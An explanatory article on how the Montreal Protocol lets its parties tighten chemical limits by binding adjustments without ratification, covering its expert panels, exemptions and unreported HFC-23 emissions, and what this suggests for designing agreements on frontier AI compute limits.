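# Montreal Protocol adjustments and whether limits on frontier AI could be tightened the same way

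## The ozone treaty and what it lets its members change without ratification

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty under which states cut, and in most cases end, their production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It has 198 parties (states, plus the European Union, that have joined the treaty), including every member of the United Nations. In November 2026 Meg Seki, who heads the treaty's secretariat, said the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Treaties of this kind usually change only when governments negotiate a new text and each of them then ratifies it. The parties can change the Protocol's text this way, through an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Article 2(9) also lets them change the limits on chemicals already in the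 treaty through an adjustment, which is a decision made at their yearly conference, the Meeting of the Parties. An adjustment binds all parties without ratification, including any that voted against it.

The first chemicals of concern were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Strong sunlight there breaks them apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in *Nature* in 1974 that CFCs were harming the layer, and in 1985 British Antarctic Survey scientists reported a hole that returned each spring over Antarctica, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*.

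In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000) describes the Protocol as the first global environmental treaty about a problem that was still only theoretical, and thinks this made flexibility more important. The Protocol builds on *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which governments adopted in March 1985. The Convention requires states to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, but sets no numerical limits or deadlines. It also allows its members to add protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987, in force since 1 January 1989, set the limits and deadlines.

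### What the Protocol counts

A chemical becomes a controlled substance under the Protocol when the parties add it to one of the treaty's annexes. For each group of controlled substances, a party must keep its yearly production and its yearly consumption within set limits. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 500 tonnes of a CFC, imports 200 and exports 300 has consumed 400 tonnes, regardless of how much it actually used.

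The parties measure new supply, at the factory and at the border, rather than what leaks into the air. A country's production figure excludes gas that it destroys by a method the parties have approved, gas that it turns entirely into other chemicals (feedstock), and recycled gas. The treaty also doesn't count gas inside finished products, so a shipload of refrigerators adds nothing to the importing country's total.

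Most ceilings are percentages of a party's own past level. For the main CFCs, the base year is 1986. Under the current text of the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries first had to stay within their 1986 level, then cut to 25 per cent of it from January 1994 and to zero from January 1996, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential. According to DeSombre, the original 1987 schedule required only a cut to half of the 1986 level by 1999. Adjustments account for the difference between the two schedules. Under Article 2(11), any party may also take stricter measures on its own.

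Article 5 let developing countries delay compliance, at first by ten years, if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head each year of the original controlled substances, the CFCs and halons (gases used against fire) in Annex A. These countries are usually called Article 5 parties. A Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to create in 1990, pays their extra costs of complying. For 2027 to 2029 the parties have agreed on US$695 million, of which $335 million is unspent money carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

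### Why changing a treaty is slow

A delegate's vote for a treaty change does not bind the delegate's country. The government must ratify the change afterwards, usually with its parliament's approval, and then send a formal instrument to the depositary, which keeps the treaty's records. The depositary for the ozone treaties is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Amendments to these treaties follow this pattern. The Vienna Convention's amendment rule, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9*, lets any party propose a change and requires the secretariat to send the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. DeSombre explains that a two-thirds majority can adopt an amendment to the Protocol, but the amendment binds only the parties that ratify it.

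The Copenhagen Amendment, which brought the pesticide methyl bromide and two families of chemicals under control, shows how long ratification can take. The parties adopted it on 25 November 1992. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a register of ratifications, lists Canada as the twentieth party to ratify, on 16 March 1994. The amendment took effect for those twenty parties, including the United States, ninety days later. India and China followed in spring 2003, Russia in December 2005 and Nepal in May 2012, nineteen and a half years after the amendment was adopted.

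Each amendment gathers ratifications at its own pace, so different states are bound by different versions of the treaty. By DeSombre's count, the Protocol had 170 parties in September 1999, of which 136 had accepted the London Amendment of 1990, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment, and 24 the two-year-old Montreal Amendment. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, an early official edition, printed the limits from the 1992 adjustments in place of the old ones, because the new limits applied to every party. The London Amendment bound only the states that ratified it, so the handbook printed it in bold beside the 1987 wording, with square brackets around the parts that would lapse for those states.

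The London meeting of June 1990 allows the clearest comparison of speed, because the parties adopted both an amendment and a set of adjustments there. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment entered into force 17 months after the adjustments, on 10 August 1992, and only for the parties that had ratified it. That date comes from the British official print, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Because the same governments approved both packages at one meeting, longer negotiations or a change of political mood before the vote can't explain the gap. The gap is the delay caused by ratification, or at least the part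 of it that entry dates show.

The parties were aware of this. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, from that same meeting, they recommended reviewing the Vienna Convention's amendment rule "with a view to expediting the amendment procedure for protocols". Yet the most recent amendment, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, still had to go through adoption and national ratification.

### What an adjustment can change

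Article 2(9)(a) contains a closed list. On the basis of expert assessments, the parties may decide to change

1. the ozone-depleting potentials in Annexes A, B, C and E;
2. the global warming potentials in Annexes A, C and F, which became adjustable through the Kigali Amendment of 2016;
3. the production and consumption limits themselves, including the "scope, amount and timing" of any change.

The parties must first try for consensus, and can decide by a qualified majority if that fails. Their decision takes effect six months after the depositary sends notice of it, unless they set another date.

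The first item needs some arithmetic. Chemicals differ widely in how much ozone a tonne of them destroys, so each has an ozone-depleting potential, a factor that converts a tonne of it into its effect relative to a tonne of a reference gas, CFC-11. CFC-11 itself has the factor 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8, and HCFC-22, a common refrigerant from a later generation, has 0.055. To find its total for a group of chemicals, a party multiplies the tonnes of each by its factor and adds up the results:

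calculated level = (tonnes of chemical 1 × factor 1) + (tonnes of chemical 2 × factor 2) + …

A thousand tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55 tonnes. The ceiling applies to the weighted sum, so a party can choose which chemicals in the group to give up first.

The parties changed one of these factors in 1995. In the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* they replaced the figure 0.7 for methyl bromide with 0.6. They also set a limit for industrial countries of 75 per cent of the 1991 level, to apply from 2001. Suppose a country consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1991:

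| | Factor 0.7 | Factor 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted total for 1991 | 700 | 600 |
| Limit at 75 per cent | 525 | 450 |
| Tonnes of methyl bromide the limit allows | 750 | 750 |

The country's counted total falls by a seventh, though its activity has not changed. Its allowance in real tonnes stays the same, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its annex and the new factor shrinks the base year and the limit in the same proportion. This holds only if the new factor also applies to the base year, which is the natural reading because the limit is itself a "calculated level" for 1991. If the parties had frozen the 1991 total at 700, the lower factor would have loosened the limit to 875 tonnes (525 divided by 0.6). Drafters of a clause with adjustable conversion factors should specify whether new factors apply to the base year.

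In a group with several chemicals, a new factor does change how much countries may use, and it helps some at the expense of others. Suppose a party consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 in the base year, a weighted total of 180, and must now halve that to 90. If it has kept only CFC-113, it may use 112.5 tonnes. If the parties then raise the factor for CFC-113 from 0.8 to 1.0, the base-year total becomes 200, half of that is 100, and the party may use only 100 tonnes, a loss of 12.5. A second party with the same history that has kept only CFC-11 would gain, going from 90 tonnes to 100. Governments are therefore likely to consider their own gains and losses even when a correction looks purely scientific.

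Global warming potentials are the equivalent measure for climate, giving the warming effect of a tonne of gas over 100 years relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Parties need them because the limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the newest group in the treaty, are set in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the text adopted at Kigali, lists values of 1,430 for HFC-134a and 675 for HFC-32. A country that replaces 1,000 tonnes of HFC-134a with 1,000 tonnes of HFC-32 imports the same amount of gas, but its counted total falls from 1.43 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 675,000.

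Two details in that text would matter to a drafter. First, many of the older HCFCs have no warming value in the table, and these default to zero until the parties supply a value by adjustment. HCFCs enter the HFC rules only through the baseline. An industrial country's HFC ceiling starts from its average HFC level in 2011 to 2013 plus a share, normally 15 per cent, of its old HCFC baseline. Replacing a zero with a positive value would therefore raise the ceiling of any country whose HCFC baseline included that chemical. Second, the adjustable values are those "specified in Group I of Annex A, Annex C and Annex F", and it is unclear whether "Group I" applies to all three annexes. If it does, the adjustable values exclude that of HFC-23, which is the highest of any HFC in the treaty (14,800), because HFC-23 is alone in Group II of Annex F.

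The third item, the limits themselves, has produced the large effects. Here the parties can bring a deadline forward, lower a percentage or insert an intermediate step. Article 2(9) does not expressly forbid them from loosening a limit. It refers to "further adjustments and reductions", and the word "adjustments" would add nothing if only reductions were possible. But "further" suggests movement in the same direction, and the preamble names the elimination of these substances as the ultimate objective. The parties' practice gives some support to the reading that allows loosening. In 1995 they allowed exceptions from the future ban on methyl bromide for "critical agricultural uses". In 1997 they changed this to "critical uses", in the same decision that moved the industrial countries' ban from 2010 to 2005, as the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* and the later texts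 printed with it show. This widened an exception within a much stricter schedule, so it falls some way short of a precedent for raising a limit. A drafter who wants a clause that only allows tightening would do well to say so in the text.

DeSombre found it "astonishing" that scholars had written so little about this procedure, because it departs from both of the usual ways to make international environmental law. In one, a commission makes rules, and each state can opt out of a new rule by objecting within a set time. In the other, every change requires ratification. Changes made under Article 2(9) do not require ratification, and parties cannot opt out of them.

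### Adding a chemical takes an amendment

Under Article 2(10), the parties must use the Vienna Convention's procedure to add a substance to an annex or remove one, and to decide which controls apply to it. This means an amendment and ratification. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the United States Congress, likewise says that new substantive obligations, including any new substance, need an amendment, while an adjustment is a more limited decision about the schedules for substances already listed.

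Some changes other than adding new chemicals also require an amendment. The parties used amendments to create the fund for developing countries, to ban trade in the newer chemicals with states outside the treaty, and to require licensing of imports and exports. They also used amendments for every change to Article 2(9) itself. *The London Amendment (1990)* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) extended the adjustable factors to the new Annex B, struck out "from 1986 levels" and replaced one of the voting conditions. The parties cannot use an adjustment to widen their own powers of adjustment, which probably makes the clause easier for a cautious government to accept.

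The parties have adopted five amendments. The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendments* lists each one with the meeting that adopted it, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of what each one added.

| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | Further CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund; a new voting rule for adjustments |
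| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons, methyl bromide |
| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | 1999 | Licences for imports and exports; ban on methyl bromide trade with states outside the Copenhagen Amendment |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | 2002 | Bromochloromethane; more controls on HCFCs; reports on some uses of methyl bromide |
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | HFCs; global warming potentials |

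An amendment needs only a small number of ratifications to enter into force, so it does so before all parties have ratified it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's timeline, it took until 2014 for all parties to ratify the first four amendments, 24 years after the London Amendment was adopted.

### The Kigali Amendment

Governments cannot use the adjustment clause to limit a substance that is not on the treaty's list. HFCs were not on it, so they had no limit that the parties could tighten. Manufacturers had adopted them as replacements for CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone, so there was at first no reason for the treaty to cover them, but many are very strong greenhouse gases. By 2016 consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

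The parties negotiated for seven years before amending the protocol to cover HFCs. They spent six of those years discussing whether and how to deal with the gases, and agreed to work towards an amendment only in 2015. They adopted it in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after a session of nearly 24 hours that included "moments of near collapse", according to IISD's observers (IISD, 2016). One difficulty was legal, because the protocol was meant to protect the ozone layer and HFCs do not deplete ozone. The parties justified the amendment on the ground that the Vienna Convention also covers changes in climate that affect the layer.

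The bargain set different schedules for different groups of countries. Industrial countries started in 2019 at 90 per cent of their baseline and go down to 15 per cent from 2036. Most Article 5 parties froze their level in 2024 and reach 20 per cent in 2045. A second group, India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, starts in 2028 and reaches 15 per cent in 2047.

The Kigali Amendment needed 20 ratifications and had them by November 2017. When it entered into force on 1 January 2019, 65 countries had ratified it, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019). Several of the largest producers and users had not. China ratified in June 2021, India in September 2021 and the United States in October 2022, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). By the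 end of October 2025, 169 parties had ratified. A year later, ten years after the amendment was adopted, 175 of 198 had. One more had joined by 18 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), and the 22 still outside included Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

The seven years of talks on HFCs were mostly due to the subject, not the amendment procedure. Governments would have argued for years under any voting rule, because they disagreed about the cost of the substitutes and who should pay for them. The procedure does account for the ten years of ratification, but even that figure overstates the harm, since the 175 parties that had ratified by October 2026 had more than 92 per cent of the world's population. A state that delays also faces little pressure for now, because the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment starts only in 2033. The ban also requires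 at least 70 parties to have ratified by then, a number the amendment passed long ago.

Now that HFCs are in Annex F, the parties can tighten their limits by adjustment, as the Kigali text expressly provides. Article 2(9)(d) makes adjustments "binding on all Parties", but an adjustment changes an existing limit, and a state that has not ratified the Kigali Amendment has no HFC limit. If the parties decided next year to lower the industrial countries' ceiling for 2029 from 30 to 25 per cent, Japan and Germany would have to comply, but Ukraine, which has not ratified the amendment, would have no new duty. On the November 2026 figures, an HFC adjustment could bind at most 176 parties. The same was true of methyl bromide adjustments in the 1990s. China had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment when the parties adjusted the methyl bromide schedule in 1995 and 1997, so neither decision could bind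 it before 2003.

Under the clause, governments must still ratify an amendment to add a new group of chemicals to the treaty, a slow step they have had to take five times since 1987. A parliament that approves an amendment also approves in advance all later adjustments to its limits, without knowing what they will be, and accepts that a majority of members may tighten them.

### Why designers of AI agreements look at the clause

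Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proposals to limit it often cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Any such cap would go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same amount of compute. If each new cap needed ratification, some states would still be applying the old one years later, as happened with the Copenhagen Amendment. This is why people who design AI agreements are interested in the Montreal Protocol, whose members agree once on what to limit and can then change the amount by a decision that binds them all.

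## Getting the technical assessment: how the advisory panels work

Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust limits and conversion factors, but the adjustments must be "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6". Since 1990, Article 6 has required the parties to assess the treaty's control measures at least every four years, using the scientific, environmental, technical and economic information available. At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they should study. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions through the secretariat.

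Three panels provide the technical assessments. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and on emissions measured in the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) tells the parties in which uses industry can replace a chemical, by when and at what cost. TEAP usually matters most for an adjustment, because a government that proposes an earlier deadline has to persuade the others that users can meet it.

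### How far the assessments bind the parties

On a strict reading, the parties have no power to adjust a limit without an assessment. They seem to accept this, at least as a formality. The consolidated text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* introduces the adjusted limits by stating that the parties adopted them "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6".

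The condition is easy to meet, though. Article 2(9) leaves the "scope, amount and timing" of an adjustment to the parties. It does not require a panel to have recommended the change, or the parties to stay within what a panel considers feasible. Under Article 6 the parties assess the control measures and the experts report conclusions, so the "assessments" are arguably the parties' own. The parties also don't need a new assessment for each adjustment. The panels completed full assessments in 1994 and 1998, and the parties adopted adjustments in 1995, 1997 and 1999, so the 1997 round must have relied on the 1994 assessment and whatever the panels had reported since. A government that thought an adjustment had no expert basis could start a dispute under the Vienna Convention, but for most parties that procedure ends in conciliation, and they need only consider the result in good faith.

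So the treaty probably requires only that an assessment exist and that the parties consider it. Anything beyond that is habit, which has lasted because many delegations have no refrigeration engineers or soil scientists of their own. The same words open Article 2(10), on adding chemicals by amendment, so they are hard to read as a special safeguard for decisions that skip ratification. A drafter who wants experts to restrain the majority would need a stronger clause, such as one requiring the parties to publish reasons whenever they set a limit tighter than the panel thinks feasible.

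### Who sits on TEAP

The parties set up four panels in 1989, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and soon merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). TEAP has technical options committees, each covering a group of uses. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) lists five: fire suppression; foams; methyl bromide; medical and chemical uses; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. The committees do most of the detailed work, and their co-chairs sit on TEAP.

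The parties' 2012 rules, published in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, give TEAP about 18 to 22 members and each committee about 20. Roughly half the members should come from Article 5 parties. Only governments can nominate TEAP members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time, with no limit on reappointment. The committees' co-chairs choose the ordinary committee members, but every nomination requires full consultation with the expert's own government. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government, a company or a campaign group.

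In September 2026 TEAP had 22 members, ten of them from Article 5 parties, according to the list in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). The Medical and Chemicals committee had 39, almost twice its intended size. It includes both lung doctors and industrial chemists because it covers asthma inhalers and the chemical industry. Five of the 39 worked for fluorochemical makers such as AGC, Chemours and Koura, and the AGC employee was one of the three co-chairs. Another five worked for drug companies that make inhalers, including AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline. A dozen described themselves as independent, and most of the others came from universities, hospitals, consultancies and research institutes. One member worked for China's environment ministry. The rules bar "a current representative of a party", but this apparently does not exclude all government employees.

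The committees write their reports by consensus, but the reports must also reflect minority views, so an outnumbered member can object without blocking the text. TEAP reviews each committee's final report and can attach comments, but it must pass the report on unchanged except for corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. Meetings are closed to observers and drafts are confidential. Outsiders can send information beforehand and comments afterwards, and the co-chairs must answer the comments.

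### Declaring interests

Every year, members must disclose who pays for their participation and any interests that could conflict with their work, such as jobs, shares, patents and research funding. They must report any change within 30 days. A member can withhold information to protect commercial or state secrets, but must then stay out of all discussion of the topic. This rule is sensible because the member who chooses secrecy bears the consequences.

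A member has a conflict of interest when a reasonable person would think that a current interest seriously impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Working for an affected company does not automatically meet this test. Strong opinions and expired interests do not count as conflicts. A chemist who retired from a producer last year, and kept no shares or pension tied to it, can therefore serve as an independent expert.

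If a TEAP member refuses to step aside from a topic, the panel needs a three-quarters majority to exclude them from it, but only a two-thirds majority to dismiss them altogether. Nobody should copy this rule, because it makes the milder sanction harder to impose.

The parties adopted these rules in stages. In 2004 they told members of the methyl bromide committee to declare their interests, but put off deciding the format of the declaration. In 2006, according to the Ozone Secretariat, Decision XVIII/19 required all members to disclose their business, government and financial interests each year, along with any company money that paid for their attendance. In 2012 the parties added the detailed procedure for excluding a member from a topic.

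### From a question to a published report

TEAP gives the parties technical information and recommendations when they ask for them. Two requests it answered in 2026 show how this works and how much depends on who holds the data.

Canada wanted the parties to approve steam plasma arc, which destroys unwanted gases at very high temperature. Without approval, countries could not deduct gas destroyed this way from their production figures. Canada submitted test results, some confidential, and the Medical and Chemicals committee asked for clarifications. The results showed that the process destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of each of four gases: CFC-11, CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a. The submission also mentioned tests on more than 60 compounds, some containing bromine, but included no data for the brominated ones. In May 2026 TEAP recommended approval only for the groups of chemicals it had seen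 data for. The parties approved the technology in November.

The other request concerned HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22. Scientists were measuring far more of it in the atmosphere than governments reported. In November 2025 the parties asked TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel to analyze the difference further, and invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain by 28 February 2026 how they estimate their emissions. China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent new information. The committee worked from March to late August. It held a hybrid meeting in April, and a small group of chemists wrote the draft. The full committee, TEAP and experts from the Scientific Assessment Panel reviewed the text in August. TEAP published it in September, ten months after the request and two months before the next Meeting of the Parties.

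Turning such a report into an adjustment takes longer still, because governments must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. A September report comes too late for that year's November meeting, so the parties could not vote on a proposal based on it until the following November, two years after they asked the question. TEAP's main yearly report comes out in May, which is either just in time or slightly too late. A government in a hurry can submit its proposal before the experts finish their assessment.

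### What TEAP leaves to the governments

TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", according to its terms of reference, and it may not judge the merit or success of national plans. It can report that foam makers could switch to another gas by a certain year and estimate the cost, but the parties choose the year. In 2007, for instance, the panels supplied estimates for phasing out HCFCs earlier, and the parties chose the dates.

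The line is less sharp in practice. TEAP makes recommendations when a decision requires it to, such as recommending approval for Canada's process. Otherwise, it says that parties "may wish to consider" something. In May 2026 it used these words about limiting the exemption for methyl bromide treatments before shipment, which is very close to recommending a policy.

TEAP's estimates do not bind the parties, as the 2026 talks on the Multilateral Fund show. In May TEAP estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. The range depended on assumptions about cost limits, small companies and the speed of spending, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026). Delegates at the Open-ended Working Group, the mid-year meeting where the parties prepare their decisions, then asked TEAP for further analyses. The new range was $1.230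 billion to $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported. The parties, whose governments also provide the money, settled on $695 million, which is between 41 and 57 per cent of the new estimate.

Evidence that a cut is feasible may not be enough to get it adopted either. In 2004 the European Community proposed new cuts to methyl bromide in Article 5 countries of 60 per cent by 2007, 75 per cent by 2009 and 95 per cent by 2012, ahead of a ban in 2015. Projects the Multilateral Fund was already paying for would remove almost half of those countries' baseline consumption of 15,500 tonnes by 2007, according to an Ozone Secretariat paper for that year's extraordinary meeting. The parties nevertheless adopted no adjustment of any kind between 1999 and 2007.

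### Exemptions: essential uses

Expert advice has most regularly affected exemptions. When a limit reaches zero, the parties can still allow some production for uses they agree are essential. Under criteria they adopted in 1992, a use qualifies if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers with CFC propellants were the main case. A government nominates the use and the amount, the relevant committee assesses the request, and the parties decide.

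Aircraft still carry halon 1301 to put out fires. New production has ended, so airlines rely on recycled stocks, which TEAP expects to run out around 2035, give or take four years. Airlines might then need an essential-use exemption, but the procedure suits aviation poorly because it starts with a single government stating how much its country needs in a given year. TEAP doubts that any government could work this out for civil aviation and has suggested that the parties consider changing the process.

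### Exemptions: methyl bromide

Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests and weeds in soil before planting, and millers and traders used it on buildings and stored food. Industrial countries had to stop using it on 1 January 2005, except for uses the parties accepted as critical. Each government could request an amount for each crop or use, and the methyl bromide committee judged the requests one by one. The parties set out the timetable in November 2004 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*.

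| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 24 January | Governments submit their requests |
| 28 February | Groups within the committee finish a first assessment and list their questions |
| 28 March | Governments answer |
| April | The committee meets and proposes an amount for each request |
| May | TEAP reviews the proposals and the secretariat publishes them |
| July | Governments can discuss the results with the committee |
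| Early August | Governments that want to appeal send new information |
| Late August | The committee reconsiders the disputed requests |
| Early October | The committee's final report reaches the parties |

The parties decided at their year-end meeting, often well before the season concerned. They considered American requests for 2010 in November 2008, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) document *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* explains. American users first had to apply to EPA, which also had to issue a rule after the parties decided. A full round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

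The burden of proof lay with the government that made the request. The committee compared methyl bromide with the alternatives on cost, crop yield and quality, and the grower's net revenue. If it proposed a cut, it had to cite evidence that alternatives worked in similar circumstances. If it had too little information, it classed the request as "unable to assess", which gave the government another chance to supply it. A use was critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption", and the requesting government, not the committee, determined whether it would.

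Two small requests for 2012 illustrate the method. Japan asked for 4.984 tonnes to fumigate chestnuts. It had registered an alternative, methyl iodide, and farmers could start training with it in 2011, so the committee recommended 3.489 tonnes, a cut of 30 per cent. The United States asked for 3.73 tonnes for cured pork. It had no registered alternative for that use, and the committee recommended the full amount.

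Large requests were more political. For 2005 the United States asked for about 39 per cent of its 1991 baseline of roughly 25,500 tonnes, much of it for strawberries, tomatoes and other field crops. The parties could not agree on exemptions in November 2003, so they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, where they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, or 35 per cent of the baseline. At most 7,659 tonnes of this could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from stocks. The parties also left part of the American request for 2006 unresolved until another extraordinary meeting in July 2005.

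Environmental groups thought that farm lobbies had inflated these figures. American companies still held large stocks of the chemical, and one group took the American government to court over its exemption rules. The government argued that soils, climates and local pesticide laws ruled out the alternatives for many growers. The 2004 rules incorporated part of this argument, requiring the committee to recommend the exemption if national or local regulations kept an alternative off the market and no other was feasible.

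The instructions that the parties gave the committee in 2004 suggest that governments seeking exemptions, who were among those parties, had complaints of their own. The committee had to state its standard assumptions openly and submit them to the parties for approval every year. It also had to explain why it treated one country's request differently from another's for the same use. These demands were fair, but they helped applicants most. A government with a pending request could talk to the committee at several stages, appeal against the result, and help approve the assumptions used to judge its request. An environmental group could submit information but had no assurance of a hearing.

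The parties did less to address experts' possible conflicts of interest. They asked for declarations of interest and left the details for later, as described above. They also wanted members with "substantive practical and first-hand experience" of pest control, and preferred people who had put more than one alternative into practice. Anyone with that background has probably worked for growers, fumigation companies or sellers of alternatives. The parties chose to balance such interests rather than exclude them.

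The exemptions shrank over time. The United States had an exemption for 562 tonnes in 2013, about 2 per cent of its baseline. The committee received the last request from any country in 2025. TEAP estimates that about 62,000 tonnes were phased out over 30 years, including cuts from before the exemptions began. Political pressure probably gave growers extra years, since the last request came two decades after the ban took effect in industrial countries. The yearly review is a likely reason the exemptions did not become permanent, because governments had to show each year that they still had no alternative, while the alternatives kept improving.

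The same treaty's limits on methyl bromide have never covered quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which kill pests in traded goods, and governments need no yearly approval for them. These treatments still consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. They are a useful but imperfect comparison, because some importing countries insist on methyl bromide and some quarantine pests are hard to kill any other way. But for pre-shipment treatments, TEAP lists several alternatives that work at least as well, including heat, cold and irradiation. Exemptions therefore seem much safer if they expire unless someone justifies them.

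### The missing HFC-23

The Kigali Amendment requires its members to destroy the HFC-23 from their chemical plants as far as practicable, and to report what escapes. For 2024 they reported 1,003 tonnes, including 938 from China, which has 23 plants. TEAP estimates that other known sources, mainly the production of ingredients for fluoropolymers such as Teflon, add 500 to 2,500 tonnes, for a total of 1,500 to 3,500. Atmospheric measurements imply emissions of 14,000 tonnes, plus or minus 1,000, in each year from 2022 to 2024.

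Even under generous assumptions, more than 9,000 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions a year remain unexplained. That is the lowest measured figure, 13,000 tonnes, minus the highest estimate from known sources and a further 200 tonnes that may form in the air from other gases. The treaty gives HFC-23 a global warming potential of 14,800, so a gap of 10,000 tonnes a year is equivalent to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

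The plants that reported figures generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, before any treatment, and reported emissions equal about 4 per cent of that. If all the missing gas came from these plants, roughly half of what they generate would have to be escaping. Some of it may instead come from plants missing from the figures, since reporting generation is voluntary and some known producers of HCFC-22 do not do it. Reported emissions also vary widely by country, averaging about 41 tonnes per plant in China and about 6 in the United States, while India reported zero. TEAP could not fully explain these differences. It found no new source large enough to matter and cautiously asked whether the data from governments are complete.

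The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, blames industry secrecy and poor monitoring. In a report quoted by Cooling Post, it argued that a lack of data "due to industry confidentiality" severely hampers TEAP's search for the sources. TEAP's account partly supports this. The Ozone Secretariat does not publish how much HFC-23 each country generates, and governments describe their methods in too little detail for TEAP to tell whether they all count the same things.

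The 2026 report was TEAP's fourth on the subject in four years. According to IISD, the mismatch between measured and reported emissions was one of the more contentious items at the November 2025 meeting. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share measurement-based emissions data voluntarily and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. They also discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, which could help locate the source, but they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision on the stations.

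More analysis by the same panels is unlikely to settle the matter. They have already checked the known sources and measurement errors, and neither accounts for the difference. They lack access to plants and plant-level records, which only governments can give them. TEAP's terms of reference also forbid it to judge national regulations, so it cannot easily say whose reports it doubts.

### Smaller committees and fewer reports

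The parties have meanwhile started to trim the system. In 2025 they considered reorganising TEAP's committees but concluded the time was not right. In November 2026 they decided to restructure the Medical and Chemicals committee, which handles HFC-23. The committees on methyl bromide and foams will report every two years, unless the parties need something sooner, and some committees will meet in person less often. TEAP will present its progress report online. As a trial, the 2027 meeting of the Open-ended Working Group will last four days instead of five.

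One reason is money. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat passed on a warning that its cash balances could fall below the required reserve by 2031. Another is that there are no critical-use requests left to judge. But the methyl bromide committee has other unfinished work. It has pointed to 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of unexplained methyl bromide emissions in China, and to surveys that found farmers and traders using the chemical where no exemption applies. With a report only every two years, the parties may hear about such problems later.

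The cuts do not affect the legal basis for an adjustment, because Article 6 still obliges the parties to carry out a full assessment every four years. But they reduce the reporting between assessments, which allowed the parties to adjust limits in years such as 1997, when the last full assessment was already three years old. TEAP may also lose experienced members. Nine of them, including two of its three co-chairs, had terms that ended in 2026 and needed a new decision by the parties to stay on.

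### What industry experts add and what they cost

Much of what TEAP needs to know is unpublished. Company chemists and engineers know whether a substitute gas corrodes a valve, how long a factory takes to convert, and which products are about to reach the market. They also cost little, because panel members volunteer their time. Without them, an assessment would probably be slower and easier for industry to dismiss.

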